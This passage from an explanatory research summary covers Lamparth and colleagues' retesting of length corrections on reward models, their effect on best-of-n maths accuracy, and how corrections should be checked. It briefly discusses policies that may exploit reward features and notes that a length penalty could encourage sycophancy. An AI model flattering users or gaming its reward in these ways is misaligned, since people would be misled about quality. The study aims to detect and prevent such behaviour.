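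Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all responses to the AlpacaEval prompts, the correction cut the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. The correlation within each prompt matters more for best-of-$n$ selection, which compares only responses to the same prompt. When the researchers used the corrected scores to select answers to school maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one of the reward models.

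None of the 30 published bias corrections in their survey came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve improved the optimised policy, but the studies hadn't measured enough other biases. Ng and colleagues' experiments have a similar gap because they scored fixed test sets and never optimised a policy.

### Checking a correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-$n$ selection or a short reinforcement learning run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. Developers should then report changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, although this will not reveal changes in features they did not measure. One reason to include sycophancy is that a length penalty could encourage it. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that sided with the person were about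 125 characters shorter. However, the GRPO runs showed no significant change in sycophancy.

Developers should also report the spread of the scores before and after the correction, because a correction can change the policy just by rescaling the reward. For example, halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the KL penalty.

If a correction lowers the true reward, the paper suggests removing only part of the feature's contribution and trying several fractions. An improvement at some fraction means the full correction went too far. If no fraction helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality. Suppose raters weight quality and length 0.7 to 0.3, and the reward model has learned equal weights. Removing about 57% of the length weight restores the right ratio, while removing all of it leaves length out of the reward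 even though the raters value it.
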